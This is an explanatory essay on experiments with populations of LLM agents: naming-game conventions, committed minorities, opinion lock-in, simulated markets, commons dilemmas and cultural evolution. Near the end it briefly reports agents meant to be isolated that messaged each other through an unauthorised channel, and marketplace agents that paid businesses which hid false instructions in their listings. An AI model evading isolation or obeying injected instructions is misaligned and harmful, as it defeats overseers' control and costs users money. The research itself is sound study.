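Every model so far has relied on guesses about how AIs would behave, such as whether they would give in to a threat or copy a successful rival. Researchers can now check some of these guesses by putting many AI agents together and observing them. Most of these experiments use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The experimenter still chooses the agents, their goals and their options, but doesn't have to specify how they respond to each other. An experiment might therefore show which of several equilibria a group reaches, even though theory alone often can't predict this.

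### How a group agrees on a name

Since the 1990s, researchers have used the naming game to study how a group comes to share a word when nobody is in charge. Each agent keeps a list of the names it knows for an object. Two agents meet at random, and one says a name from its list. If the listener already knows that name, both agents delete every other name from their lists. Otherwise, the listener adds the name to its list.

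Suppose there are two names, A and B. An agent that knows only B learns A when it hears it, and then knows both. If it hears A again, it forgets B, and if it hears B, it forgets A. Agents who know both names therefore tend to end up with the more common one. If 40 per cent of agents know only A, 30 per cent know only B and 30 per cent know both, A has a lead of 10 percentage points. If each agent speaks about once a round, the lead grows per round by its size times the share of agents who know both. Here that is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 percentage points. The lead keeps growing until everyone knows only A. An even split doesn't last either, because chance soon gives one name a lead.

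*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether groups of LLMs come to agree on a shared convention. Each group contained 24 copies of one model. When two agents met, each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five meetings, and nobody told them that they belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, the group settled on one letter by about round 15. Groups of the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. In tests with Llama 3, groups of 200 also reached agreement.

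In theory, each letter should win equally often, but some won far more than others. When the choice was between Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 51 per cent of the time, which could easily be chance. After one meeting, nearly all of them kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't. If they had always done this, two agents who disagreed would have swapped letters, and M would not have become more common.

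The bias appeared when the agents had more to remember. If M had matched once and then failed, an agent switched to Q 84 per cent of the time, while an agent with the same history for Q switched to M 94 per cent of the time. When two such agents disagree, the expected number choosing M next rises from 1 to about 1.1. This small advantage built up over many meetings until all 40 groups settled on M, which nobody could have predicted by asking a single agent to pick a letter.

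### How few agents can change it

Now suppose that everyone knows only B, and a few committed agents join who always say A, whatever they hear. They keep teaching A to the others, but the majority converts most of those agents back to B. In the two-name model, if 8 per cent of agents are committed, the group settles with about 79 per cent still knowing only B. Once the committed share passes about 9.8 per cent, everyone ends up with A.

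Ashery and colleagues ran the same test on LLMs by adding committed agents to groups that already agreed on a letter. The table shows how often each model's favoured letter won in the original game, and the smallest share of committed agents that overturned agreement on each letter.

| Model | Groups that chose the favoured letter | Share needed to overturn it | Share needed to overturn the other letter |
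|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 2 | 36 of 40 | 67% | 46% |
| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 13% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 of 40 | 42% | 0% |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents. A group that always chose Q was in a Nash equilibrium, because both letters had the same payoff and no agent could gain by switching first. An analyst who knew only the payoffs could not have foreseen that the group would leave that equilibrium.

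Experiments with people have put the threshold at about 25 per cent. The LLMs' thresholds vary too much to suggest a general figure for AIs, though the rows are not strictly comparable because the Llama 3 groups were twice as large and had shorter memories. The game was also very simple, with randomly paired agents and meaningless letters. Some agents accepted a loss to hurt their partner, as if they thought the game was competitive.

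### Opinions and shared mistakes

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) extends this work from letters to opinions, using nine models and a hundred pairs of opposing views. Its agents tended to side with the majority, although each model also favoured particular views. In groups of 50, the final opinion could depend on which view was more common at the start. A few hostile agents could push a group past a tipping point, and the shift lasted after they stopped. So a forecaster would need to know the group's history as well as its members' preferences.

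These results might not hold in much larger groups. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) found that agents become less likely to follow the majority as a group grows, until agreement becomes practically impossible.

People can also become part of such a process. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that learns opinions from its users and repeats them back. The users treat its answers as independent evidence, even though the answers partly consist of their own views, so they count the same evidence twice.

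In one mathematical model, 100 users and an AI estimate an unknown quantity, and each user keeps receiving new measurements. The AI gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁ relative to its own, and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂. Every trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the influence of old opinions by 100λ₁λ₂. If both weights are 0.09, this factor is 0.81, so old opinions fade and new measurements eventually correct any mistake. If both are 0.11, the factor is 1.21, and the influence of old opinions grows much faster than new measurements add up, so the group becomes certain of a wrong answer.

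An AI with millions of users would not necessarily pass this threshold, because it would probably give each user less weight. If λ₁ were 1 divided by the number of users, the multiplier would equal λ₂, which would stay below 1 as long as people trusted the AI less than themselves.

Qiu and his colleagues also simulated the process with 100 agents running GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents repeatedly consulted an adviser that could see all their beliefs, and on each of four political and social topics they ended up close together near one extreme. Evidence from real users is more mixed. In a year of ChatGPT conversations about morality, politics and religion, the range of ideas narrowed among people using GPT-4 but widened among those using GPT-3.5. The trend in this range turned downwards after each of three model updates, but the researchers don't know why.

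### Markets, fisheries and programs

Buyers in economic models usually take the best offer. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft tested whether AI agents do the same in *Magentic Marketplace*, using simulated markets of up to 100 AI customers and 300 AI businesses. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the search tool found the three best businesses for each request, some models got their customers close to the best possible result. But in a separate test, the agents took the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever took the third.

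Suppose one restaurant immediately offers a customer's agent a meal for $12, and another offers the same meal for $9 a second later. An agent that accepts the first offer costs its customer $3. The faster restaurant then has no reason to lower its price, so competition would reward speed instead of quality.

Customers also fared worse when the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three. Their total benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and 44 per cent with GPT-5, though the experimenters had set GPT-5 to do very little reasoning. None of the agents learned from earlier purchases. In a lasting market, customers might switch to agents that compared offers, so the experiment shows only how competition would begin.

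Groups can also ruin themselves by using too much of a shared resource. Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to 100. If each takes 10 tonnes a month, they can fish forever. If each takes 11, the stock falls to 90, then 70, then 30, and in the fourth month they cannot all take their share.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) tested whether LLM agents could sustain a shared resource in three scenarios involving a fishery, a pasture and pollution. Most models failed, and even the best kept the resource going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), each run had five agents using the same model, and in one version they were warned what would happen if everyone took too much. If such a warning prevents collapse, the agents' problem is poor foresight,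 which stronger models might overcome, but if it doesn't, the agents may be too selfish to cooperate.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, agents running the Kimi K2 model wrote programs to play games for them and could read their opponent's previous program. The researchers told one type of agent to maximise its score without deception, another to deceive when that helped, and a third only to maximise its score. They then used the average scores to calculate which type would spread if successful types multiplied.

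In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, players collect coins on a grid, and a player loses 2 points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. Agents that maximised their own score took over this game from every starting mix. The same model with the same instructions therefore produced different long-run outcomes in different games. All the matches had only two players, and no population actually evolved.

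### Larger and less controlled groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to real evolution. It simulates 512 users who each choose an AI model and give it general instructions, and less successful users imitate more successful ones. The users' agents play games about shared resources and common risks in groups of 4 or 64. With moderate pressure to imitate and some random changes, the population keeps fluctuating around a typical mix of approaches, and no single approach takes over completely. A forecaster could perhaps predict this mix without predicting what any one user would do. But the users can only choose among the models and games that the experimenters provide.

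Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, lets researchers study much larger groups outside the laboratory. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of their communities and enforced them on others. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers about 185,000 agents, finds many of the statistical patterns seen in human online communities. It also acknowledges doubts about whether all the accounts belong to AIs. Even if they do, the agents may be imitating the human forums in their training data, and a month is too short to show whether their norms last.

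### What the experiments leave out

The agents in a group are often copies of one model, so a population of 24 may vary much less than 24 people would. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text. When Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, groups consistently settled on A, which single agents already preferred. Forty runs of the same model can show that it behaves consistently, but they are weak evidence about other kinds of AI. Even for that model, 40 identical results are compatible with exceptions in as many as 7 per cent of runs.

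It is also hard to tell why a group behaves as it does. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out that agents might all contribute to a common fund because they imitate each other, because they share expectations, or because they hope for favours in return. Groups with these different motives would look the same until something changed. If the favours stopped, agents who had contributed only to earn them would have no reason to continue, while imitators might carry on.

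The experimenter's rules can determine the outcome too. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), agents start with 10 units and take turns giving to each other, and the recipient gets twice what the donor gives. The best-performing half survives to the next generation. Suppose A gives B 5 units and B gives nothing back. A ends with 5 and B with 20. In another pair, each agent gives half of its units on its turn, so they end with 25 and 10. Selecting the richer agent from the first pair would keep B, which gave nothing, while selecting the pair with more units in total would keep the two agents that gave.

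Most of these experiments don't let agents copy themselves, merge, seize each other's resources or rewrite the rules, although these abilities are what make the long run so hard to predict. Real agents may also do things their designers never intended. For example, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, found that about 1,200 agents, each meant to be isolated from the others, had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel.

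### Cultural evolution as a general theory

Michael Muthukrishna, who was on the programme of the Berkeley workshop, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich have argued that psychology needs a general theory to connect its many separate findings. They offer the example of cultural evolution, which holds that people copy ideas and skills selectively, often from successful people or the majority, and that useful practices build up over generations.

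Muthukrishna and his colleagues tested part of the theory in 2013 by having volunteers learn to use image-editing software from earlier volunteers. Over ten generations of volunteers, skill rose steadily when each person could learn from five predecessors, but did not improve when each could learn from only one. The result suggests that a group's abilities depend on how its members are connected as well as on how clever each one is, which could also be true of AIs.

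A simple equation shows how the theory could connect the LLM experiments. Let *p* be the share of agents that follow a new practice, *s* how strongly agents copy it because it is more successful, and *c* how strongly they copy the majority. The share then changes by *p*(1 − *p*)[*s* + *c*(2*p* − 1)] per round. When *c* = 0, this has the same form as the equation for the hawk-dove game, because copying a successful strategy has the same effect as having more offspring.

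If *s* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.5, the new practice spreads only after 40 per cent of agents have adopted it. If *c* falls to 0.12, about 8 per cent is enough, and if *c* is below 0.1, a single agent could start the change. An experimenter who measured *s* and *c* for several models could predict how a new group would behave and then check the prediction. That would test the theory better than another demonstration that AIs can form conventions.

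Cultural evolution may be a poorer guide to superintelligent agents. People copy each other partly because working everything out alone takes so long. A superintelligence might judge each practice on its merits and ignore the majority, in which case *c* would be close to zero. But it would still benefit from copying agents that had information it lacked. In a naming game, it would also want to choose the majority's name, because the aim is to match other agents' choices.

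### Which results would have to last

Findings that depend on poor reasoning will probably disappear as models improve. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, only the most powerful models ever sustained their resource. In the simulated market, GPT-4o often paid businesses that hid false instructions in their descriptions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never did. Every model tested favoured the first offer, but a more capable agent would presumably wait when a better price was worth the delay.

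Coordination seems to change in the opposite direction. De Marzo and his colleagues found that the size of the largest group that can agree grows exponentially with the models' language ability. For the best models of 2024, it was already larger than a typical informal human group. If this trend continued, AIs might eventually share conventions across the whole world. The trend would be evidence about the long run only if it continued through several more generations of models and held for groups that mix models from different developers.

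The effect of a group's starting point is more likely to last, because it doesn't have to come from a mistake. Two equally good names would be equally good for a superintelligence too, so the group's choice could still depend on chance. However, stronger agents might be better at recognising an obvious choice, as the Llama 3 agents perhaps did when they settled on A. Researchers could repeat the naming game with each new generation of agents and see whether different groups still chose different names. They could also check whether the thresholds for committed minorities moved closer together.

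The agents would also need something to disagree about, like the two AIs with rival plans for a power station. Experimenters could make one name worth 70 points and the other 30 to half the agents, and reverse the values for the rest. They could then let agents copy themselves or leave the group. A convention that survived these changes across many models would be better evidence about the long run than any result from a game in which everyone wants to agree.
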